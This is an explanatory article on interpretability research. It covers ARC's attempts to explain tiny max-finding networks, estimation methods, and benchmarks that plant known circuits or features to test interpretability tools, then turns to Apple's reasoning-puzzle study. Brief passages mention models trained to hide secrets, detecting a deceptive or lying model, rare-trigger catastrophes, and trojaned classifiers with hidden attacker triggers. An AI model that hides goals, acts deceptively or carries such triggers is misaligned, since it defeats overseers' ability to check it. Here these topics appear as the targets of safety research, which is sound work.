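| Below *px*<sub>0</sub> | Second | *B*(*rx*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) |
| Between *px*<sub>0</sub> and *rx*<sub>0</sub> | Both | (*Ap* + *Br*)*x*<sub>0</sub> − (*A* + *B*)*x*<sub>1</sub> |
| Above *rx*<sub>0</sub> | First | *A*(*px*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) |

Since *p* is at most 1 and *r* is at least 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> is always the smaller number in the first row, where Δ is positive, and the larger in the last row, where Δ is negative, so the network makes no mistakes in these two regions. The middle region contains the line *x*<sub>0</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the network is perfect in that region only if *Ap* + *Br* equals *A* + *B*. Three similar regions cover negative values of *x*<sub>0</sub>, with *q* and *s* in place of *r* and *p*.

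Training made the two coefficients in each middle region equal to within about 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048. The line on which the network changes its answer is therefore very slightly tilted from *x*<sub>0</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub>. A slope that is off by 1/2,048 near 45 degrees tilts the line by half that, in radians, and the two middle regions each contain one such sliver. Pairs of numbers from a bell curve are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is

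1/(2π × 2<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The surprise comes from three sets of checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights in *W*<sup>hh</sup> is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
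| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients in the two middle regions agree to within 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup> | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The 4 bits may be double counting, because the formulas for the outer regions show that those comparisons follow from the sizes of *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. A total of 36 would lead to the same conclusion. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal. But it did not measure the bits of optimisation separately, so its claim of full understanding rests partly on that judgement.

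The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network. If *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are all exactly 1, the middle regions disappear and no errors remain.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region separately works for two neurons and two numbers. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list of numbers, and each region requires more computation and adds surprise. With enough regions, the checks would take more bits than the weights themselves, so they would explain nothing.

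The 32-parameter network is already too deep for this approach to count as a good explanation. ARC found that parts of the network were approximately mirror images, so one check could cover several regions. Its researchers produced two estimates that used different amounts of computation and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that they reached a full understanding as measured by surprise accounting.

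For the 432-parameter network, they looked instead for small groups of neurons that take little input from the rest. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 approximately follow these rules, where the right-hand side uses the values from before the new number *x*:

- neuron 2 becomes neuron 2 + neuron 4;
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(*x* − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neuron 2 therefore holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Added together, they give the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Three more neurons build on these two:

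- neuron 7 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − *x*);
- neuron 6 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 − *x*);
- neuron 1 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − *x*).

If these rules held exactly, the list 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 would produce the following values:

| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
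| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

In the last row, neuron 7 holds 1.7, the gap between the maximum, 2.0, and the latest number, 0.3. Neuron 6 holds the gap calculated without the number one place back, and neuron 1 holds it without the number two places back. Leaving out 1.2 doesn't change the gap, but leaving out 2.0 reduces it to 0.9, which can happen only if 2.0 was the maximum. Adding 0.9 to 0.3 then gives 1.2, the second-largest number.

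ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that calculates the maximum ten times, leaving out a different number each time. It has 22 neurons and is 99% accurate. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it probably does part of the calculation differently.

ARC could not explain much more than this. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections to the rest, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one. The rules above are also approximate, and their errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. Most importantly, ARC can't use what it knows about these five neurons to explain why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 85%.

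### Readers' attempts and earlier puzzles

ARC invited others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. In the discussion, one reader found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared.

Keane went further by setting all but the two largest inputs to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100% and made the network easier to follow. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, the steps are linear and can be multiplied into a single matrix. Each pair of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers needs its own matrix, so a list of ten needs 90. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt the network's performance, so no small group of neurons could replace the whole network.

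These attempts explain much more of the network than the five neurons do, but neither reader turned the findings into an estimate of the network's accuracy. The readers discovered many of the patterns by running the network, while ARC's test requires deducing them from the weights. An estimate would also have to account for the eight smaller numbers that Keane set to zero, since those seem to cause the mistakes.

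No later solution appears to have settled the matter. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher speaking personally admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator.

Earlier puzzles had different standards for success. In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged researchers to recover the rules he had used to label the training data of two small networks, one that classified images of handwritten digits and one that classified pairs of numbers. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that others solved both within months, the second with some reservations. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains the reservations. It shows how the second network labels pairs, but argues that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's rule from the network because the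 network had never learned it. It may therefore be impossible to recover the intended rule from a network's weights, even when researchers can find the mechanism the network uses instead.

The trading firm Jane Street avoided this problem by designing a network by hand and publishing all its weights. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes the network, which outputs 0 for almost every input. Random sampling would therefore suggest that it always outputs 0, so solvers had to examine the weights. Jane Street wasn't sure at first that anyone could solve the puzzle, but somebody did. Solvers could recover the designer's plan for this network, whereas a trained network may not have a plan that anyone would recognise.

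### Proofs and estimates

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier numerical measure of how good an explanation is. It uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A better explanation should make the proof shorter or bring that figure closer to the true accuracy.

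Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. If each list has four numbers and each number has 64 possible values, it is possible to prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding it by trying all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) lists. A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, using facts about the mechanism such as how reliably the network attends to the largest number. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave better guarantees.

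The main obstacle was that small irregularities in the weights add up. Suppose 100 of them can each change a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all 100 changing it in the same direction, for a total of 1. If they are independent, the total will typically be about 0.1 or less. A mechanistic estimate may assume independence unless there is a known reason not to. That assumption may be wrong, but it lets the estimate stay close to the truth in cases where a proof can guarantee almost nothing.

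ARC has moved between these approaches. It once described its research as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification, and awestover, in *ARC formal verification*, discusses the compact-proofs paper together with a heuristic estimator for the same task. For safety, a useful proof would be better than an estimate if anyone could get one. But neither approach has yet produced a complete account of a trained network with even a few hundred parameters that competes with running the network.

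### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which pass their input through a series of layers without recurrence. The weights are random, but the method uses each network's specific weights to estimate its average output.

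The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, how the weights change it, without ever running the network on an input. It describes each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones measure how values vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the distributions stay close to bell curves and a few orders are enough. If the method tracks orders up to *K* in a network with *n* neurons per layer, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*<sup>*K*</sup>.

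For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, Wu and colleagues proved that the method needs time proportional to *n*/ε<sup>2</sup>, while sampling needs *n*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

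The new method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Sampling with 5,695 runs gives almost no information about the probability of an event that happens once in 570,000 runs. With about the same number of operations, the new method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30%.

None of this solves the 432-parameter network. The method saves time by ignoring most high-order cumulants, but training can make particular ones important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the remaining step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder and suspects that it will need extra "advice" about which deviations to track.

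The 432-parameter network is also narrow and recurrent. Wu and colleagues' guarantee depends on width, and they do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on narrow random networks at high precision. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones because they reuse the same weights at every step, which lets complicated structure arise more easily.

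ARC has since offered prizes for better methods on random networks. These include $10,000 and then $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution in two phases of a contest, according to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. *Predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, appears to describe the same contest and reports that careful sampling was still the best approach in the first phase. This needn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because their advantage depends on the network's shape and the computing budget, but it suggests that sampling remains hard to beat in practice, even when the weights are random.

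### Whether small networks should come first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its priorities to proxy tasks on real models. A proxy task stands in for a safety problem and has a measurable result, such as whether a tool can uncover a secret that a model was trained to hide. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had led the work on modular addition, so the team knew well what complete reverse engineering involves.

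Proxy tasks show fairly quickly whether a technique is useful. Researchers can compare it with something simpler, like asking the model directly, and drop it if it does no better. A partial explanation may also be enough. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying might need to understand only one part of it.

AlgZoo itself provides some support for this view. If a capable team can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, the same approach seems unlikely to work on models with a trillion, especially while those models are changing so quickly.

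ARC draws the opposite lesson from the same failure. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to understand one completely should first be able to understand a tiny network that does only that. ARC thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormously complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Researchers are also less likely to fool themselves when they study a small network. In a large model, a plausible account of a few neurons might pass for a full explanation, but the five neurons in the 432-parameter network show how much such an account can leave out.

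That argument is strong against researchers who want complete explanations of large models, but much weaker against the DeepMind team, which is not relying on such explanations. To persuade that team, ARC needs to show that partial explanations and behavioural tests won't be enough. Its best argument for this is about events too rare to appear in tests.

*Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>−18</sup>, and sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to estimate it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. A behavioural proxy task might never trigger the catastrophe, so it would not reveal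 the danger if a change in circumstances made the conditions common.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director presents its programme as a backup in case existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The director puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20% to 30%, and ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The programme is based on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which the director considers less likely than not.

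These figures are one person's judgement, but they make the disagreement narrower than it first appears. Somebody can accept all of them and still think that most researchers should work on real models, since a 10% chance may justify a few teams but not a whole field. According to the essay, if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, so trying it would risk less time and effort than an open-ended programme.

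A different criticism is that ARC's standard of explanation is too strict. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a researcher who had left ARC, points out that some of what a network does has no explanation inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and an explanation of the model doesn't have to account for the 2008 election. But if researchers may treat the link between the two names as a brute fact, they need a reason not to treat "the model behaves well in tests" as one too.

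Another concern in the essay is that a search for explanations could waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts. A search that rewards deeper explanations might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never get to the question of whether the model is deceptive. The former researcher doubted that ARC's work on the second-largest-number networks would help with this problem, since it makes little sense to ask what such a small network "understands".

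In a 2026 reply, ARC gives up part of the earlier position and makes the rest more ambitious. An explanation can still take facts about the outside world from data, but ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. It would even expect to deduce how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a comparable number of games. The networks in AlgZoo have inputs that come from a known formula and a task with an exact definition, so on this view nobody can blame the missing explanation on some unexplained fact about the world.

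This answers the criticism for toy tasks but leaves the hardest part for later. Any model that poses a realistic safety problem will have learned from real data, so ARC will have to separate what the model learned about the world from how it computes with that knowledge.

The standard is also lenient in that ARC does not require a person to be able to follow the explanation, which may be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. An algorithm could therefore meet the challenge for the 432-parameter network by giving accurate estimates, even if the people who ran it still had no idea what the other 11 neurons do.

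The smallest networks also may not be the easiest place to start. Wu and colleagues' method improves as networks get wider, and a network with few neurons may have to use each of them for several purposes. That would fit Keane's finding that almost none could be removed. Training a wider network on the same ten-number task would keep the rule just as simple, and could show whether the difficulty comes from training itself or from fitting the computation into 16 neurons.

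## Testing interpretability tools where the answer is known

ARC can at least check an explanation of an AlgZoo network against the network's accuracy. A researcher can give a plausible explanation of some behaviour in a large language model, but nobody knows the correct explanation to compare it with.

Experimenters can test an interpretability tool by building a known mechanism or set of features into a model or dataset and checking the tool's output against what they built in. They may write a program into a network's weights, train a network to follow a chosen mechanism, or generate artificial network activity from chosen features.

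### Casper's hidden rules

Casper's two challenges used a weaker kind of planting, since he chose only the labelling rule and the network learned its own mechanism during training. He didn't want solvers to pick their own tasks, because researchers who choose which network to explain may choose one that happens to be easy.

His image network gave each picture of a handwritten digit a label of 0 or 1, and was right about 96% of the time. The hidden rule compared each picture with one particular picture of a "1" by adding up the differences between their pixels. Pictures very similar to that "1" or very different from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0.

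In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn describe how they solved each challenge in about 24 working hours. They began with a layer of 200 neurons near the network's output. When they reduced its activity to two dimensions, the points for the pictures formed a V, with label 0 at the corner and label 1 along both arms. They then generated the pictures that most strongly activated each neuron and found 48 neurons that detected something like a "1", 31 that detected its negative image, and 121 that did nothing. The network gives the label 1 when either group of detectors is active enough.

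The rule they wrote down looks different from Casper's. It multiplies each pixel *x<sub>i</sub>* of a picture by *c<sub>i</sub>* − ½, where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the matching pixel of the reference picture, and adds up the results. But if every *c<sub>i</sub>* is either 0 or 1, then

Σ|*x<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*| = Σ*c<sub>i</sub>* − 2Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*(*c<sub>i</sub>* − ½),

so the two measures carry the same information. They differ only where the reference picture has grey pixels.

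To test the mechanism, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activity with its activity on another picture that is equivalent under the explanation. About 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Setting neurons to zero had given misleading results because zero wasn't the resting level of the neurons that detected the negative.

This success is weaker evidence for the tools than it looks. Casper had published the reference picture as a hint, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used it to work out what the two arms of the V meant. Another person used the hint to find the rule by trying out inputs, without looking inside the network. Casper regretted giving the hint, though he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

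The other network was a transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112. The hidden rule starts a total at zero and changes it in four steps:

1. Add 3 if *x*<sup>2</sup> is less than 200√*y*.
2. Subtract 2 if *y*<sup>2</sup> is less than 600√*x*.
3. Round *x*<sup>1.5</sup> down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5 and add the result.
4. If the total is now below −3 and *y* is less than 133 − *x*, add 5.5.

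The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. The pair (9, 20) gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so its label is 0, while (10, 20) gives 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, so its label is 1.

The transformer trained on half of the pairs and got about 97% of the rest right. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* shows that it had mostly memorised the shapes that the label-1 pairs make on a 113 × 113 grid, although such accuracy would normally be good evidence that it had learned the rule. It stored the shapes compactly as two patterns. Each number contributes a fixed amount to each pattern, and the network answers 1 when both patterns exceed their thresholds. Causal scrubbing preserved 94% of the network's performance.

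Testing on random held-out pairs couldn't reveal this, because a network that interpolates between memorised pairs labels most of the held-out ones correctly. The case also shows why a labelling rule is a poor standard for judging explanations of a network's mechanism. If Casper had insisted on recovering the rule, he would have rejected a good description of the network.

### Whether toy problems have held the field back

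Casper accepted the solution but saw the result as a warning that, if networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning programs, researchers shouldn't expect to find many neat algorithms like the one for modular addition. He argued that too much interpretability work used toy problems and hand-picked tasks, and that the field had produced few, if any, tools that engineers could use on real problems.

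Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't consider the missing rule a failure, because they wanted to know what the network was doing and had mostly found out. Casper partly agreed, but replied that the missing rule weakens the hope of learning new facts about the world by inspecting models, since even a well-understood network may not contain the rule behind its data.

A commenter on Casper's retrospective defended toy problems because they take few resources, let more people take part and can isolate one difficulty at a time. The commenter argued that they are especially useful for immature methods, and that researchers can discard the methods that don't scale. Casper answered that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

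These positions are compatible. The commenter's defence works only if researchers go on to run the larger test, and Casper complains that they often don't. This example gives less support to his broader claim about interpolation, because he deliberately made the rule awkward and a single network can't show what most networks do.

### Writing a program into the weights

An experimenter who wants to know the mechanism as well as the labelling rule can skip training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change each item in a sequence separately, as ordinary neuron layers do, and others gather information from different positions, as attention does.

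Their main example calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it works as follows:

| Character | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce.
3. It turns each operation into a block of neurons or an attention head.
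4. It arranges these blocks in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the activity that passes between layers.
6. It writes out the weights.

For the example, that activity has 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold the bottom two rows of the table.

The working parts of this network are known exactly, so a tool that looks for them should pick out one neuron layer and one attention head, and reject the two other layers, which do nothing. Such tools are often scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen connection in the mechanism above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1.

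Compiled networks are very different from trained ones, however. Most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension, so a tool might succeed just by finding the nonzero weights. Lindner and colleagues compressed the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and represented less important ones with some overlap, as trained networks are thought to do. But compression keeps the compiled structure, including the parts that do nothing.

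### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the known mechanism but trained the weights. They started from a design, usually a Tracr program, and assigned each of its parts to a part of a new transformer. They then trained the transformer to respond as the design would when they replaced a part's activity on one input with its activity on another.

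Suppose the design computes 3*x* + 2, and one node of the network should hold 3*x*. The experimenter runs the network on *x* = 1 but replaces that node's value with its value for *x* = 4. The output should change from 5 to 14.

This test alone can miss computation in parts of the network outside the design. For example, two spare nodes could hold *x* and −*x* and both feed into the output. They normally cancel out, so the network passes. But if the experimenter replaces only the first spare node's value with its value for *x* = 4, the output becomes 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped activity in parts outside the design. Without the penalty, those parts often affected the output.

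The finished collection has 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the weights of Tracr's own models are. Their planted circuits are slightly less certain than Tracr's, because setting the activity of components outside the circuits to zero still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues note that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, but also that many researchers consider setting activity to zero an unreliable test.

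They compared five tools on 16 of the networks. One of them, ACDC, finds a circuit by intervening on connections and checking the effect. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can mask without harming performance. In an earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two had performed about equally. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each connection without making the change. A refined version of edge attribution patching, which averages gradients over several intermediate points, did about as well as ACDC.

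Part of ACDC's advantage may come from how the networks were trained. Training each one until it followed its design perfectly seems to have left very small gradients, which would put tools that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

### Generating data from known features

Other tools look for features instead of circuits. A network seems able to represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to separate these features by rewriting the larger network's activity as a sum of a few of them at a time.

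A two-dimensional example shows why this is hard to check. Suppose the true features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the first is active with strength 2 and the third with strength 1, the network's activity is (2.6, 0.8). A sparse autoencoder could reproduce this exactly as 2.6 of the first feature and 0.8 of the second. It would use the right number of features, but one of them would be the second feature instead of the third.

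With synthetic data, the experimenter decides which features are active and can check a tool's answer against them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) places 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some are much more common than others, and many form trees, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only when a general one such as "animal" is. One score measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. Another, F1, treats each learned feature as a detector and penalises both false alarms and misses.

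The best sparse autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the data. Good reconstruction also didn't reliably indicate that a design had found the right features. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activity best but recovered the features poorly, and when the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

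The autoencoders had only 4,096 features to represent 16,384, so some mixing was to be expected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this as realistic, since large models probably have more features than any autoencoder can represent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active, and gave each autoencoder the same number of features and the same average number active.

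| Design | Recovered when all features were equally common | Recovered when some were much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker designs still explained about 67% of the variation in the activity when all features were equally common. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the task was possible. The second column is harder to interpret because the rarest features appeared only about once in 300,000 examples, and the autoencoders may not have seen enough of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a theoretical study, also concludes that sparse autoencoders generally can't recover every feature unless very few are active at once.

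Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where the correct features aren't known. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, random starting values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on automated ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on using a few features to classify text (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted edits to a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). They weren't entirely random, since their other parts could still learn. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

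In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used planted features to check the tests themselves. He built synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, and included a perfect autoencoder that used the true features. One test, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how much removing features linked to a misleading clue reduces a classifier's bias. At its usual setting, the test ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. When it removed 500 features, better autoencoders tended to score worse.

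Evidence from a real language model supports the verdict too, since scores on that version of the test fell as the autoencoders trained. The most reliable test was sparse probing, which checks whether a few learned features are enough to identify a concept. But nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% on its simplest synthetic tasks, even though some matched the true features much better than others.

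### Comparison with less artificial tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability tools on language models that nobody designed to contain a particular mechanism. It uses four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: working out who received something in a sentence about two people, doing one- and two-digit arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and answering school science questions.

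One track of the benchmark tests tools that look for circuits. Without a known correct circuit to compare against, Mueller and colleagues have to judge a circuit by its behaviour. They keep the connections that a tool ranks highest, replace the activity in the others with activity from a different input, and measure how much the model's preference for the right answer changes. The score is the average change over circuits of many sizes, and 0 is best.

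They also trained a network with a planted circuit for the two-person task, following InterpBench, which allows a direct comparison:

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged over activity | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, average replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
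| Attribution patching, replacements from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity between connected parts | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Changing each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The rankings agree only in part. Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tried on all three networks, the rank correlation between results on the planted circuit and on Qwen-2.5 is about 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between the planted circuit and GPT-2 Small is about zero, largely because the method of changing each connection in turn came last on the planted circuit and first on GPT-2 Small. Without that method, the correlation is about 0.35. Averaging gradients over inputs performed best overall on the real models but was only middling on the planted circuit.

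Some of this disagreement arises because the scores measure different things. AUROC measures whether a tool found the right connections, while the score for real models measures whether the chosen connections reproduce the behaviour. The behavioural test replaces activity with activity from another input, which favours tools that make the same kind of replacement. The planted results also come from only one network.

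Agreement is better in the other track, which tests whether a tool can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition problem. If the tool has found the right place, replacing the value stored there during 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search, the best method overall, uses the hypothesised variable to learn where to look. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. When Gemma-2 answered the easier science questions, distributed alignment search located the position of the right choice with an average success rate of 76%, compared with 63% for neurons and 54% for autoencoder features. On addition, all three scored between 31% and 33% on the same model. Supervised methods had also beaten sparse autoencoders on the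 synthetic data.

### Why failure counts for more than success

When a tool fails to find a planted answer, that is usually strong evidence against the tool. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test" because it gives sparse autoencoders the kind of features they were designed to find. But a tool that succeeds may be relying on something that makes the planted mechanism unusually clean, such as Tracr's separate dimensions or the equally common features on which TopK did well.

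Failing a planted test can be stronger evidence about a tool than passing one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 95% of the tools that work on real models would pass the test, and so would 50% of the tools that don't. If a tool starts with a 50% chance of working on real models, passing raises that chance to only about 66%, but failing lowers it to about 9%.

The calculation depends on the first figure, and planting a circuit can make a test harder as well as easier. InterpBench's small gradients may have lowered the scores of tools that would work on ordinary networks. Changing each connection in turn did worse than random on the planted circuit but best on GPT-2 Small, although Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Before rejecting a tool, researchers should check whether it failed because of something peculiar to the planted network.

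To get stronger evidence that a tool works, researchers can plant a known answer in a more realistic network. Casper's next competition used image classifiers with trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an output chosen by the attacker. The network has learned to classify real photographs, but the experimenter knows exactly what the trigger is. With the best existing tool, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

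## Puzzles used to test claims that models reason

Reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. As with other commercial models, they may solve a well-known problem only because they have seen it before. Puzzles partly avoid this difficulty because an experimenter can make them larger than any version likely to be on the internet. Their rules also fit in a paragraph, and a short program can check every move.

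### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | What makes it harder | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | More disks | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 for *n* disks |
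| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | More checkers | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | More pairs | 11 for three pairs and a boat for two |
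| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack | More blocks | Depends on the pattern |

The researchers compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning at length first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

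The models also wrote less as they approached the point of collapse, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Following an algorithm should take less work than devising one, so Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

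Solution length didn't predict how well a model would do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggest this is because larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. That may be true, but nobody outside the company that trained a model can check it.

### Impossible puzzles, long answers and programs

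Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which was written by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had marked models as failing these unsolvable puzzles. They removed the puzzles from a revised version of their paper, and replied that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable.

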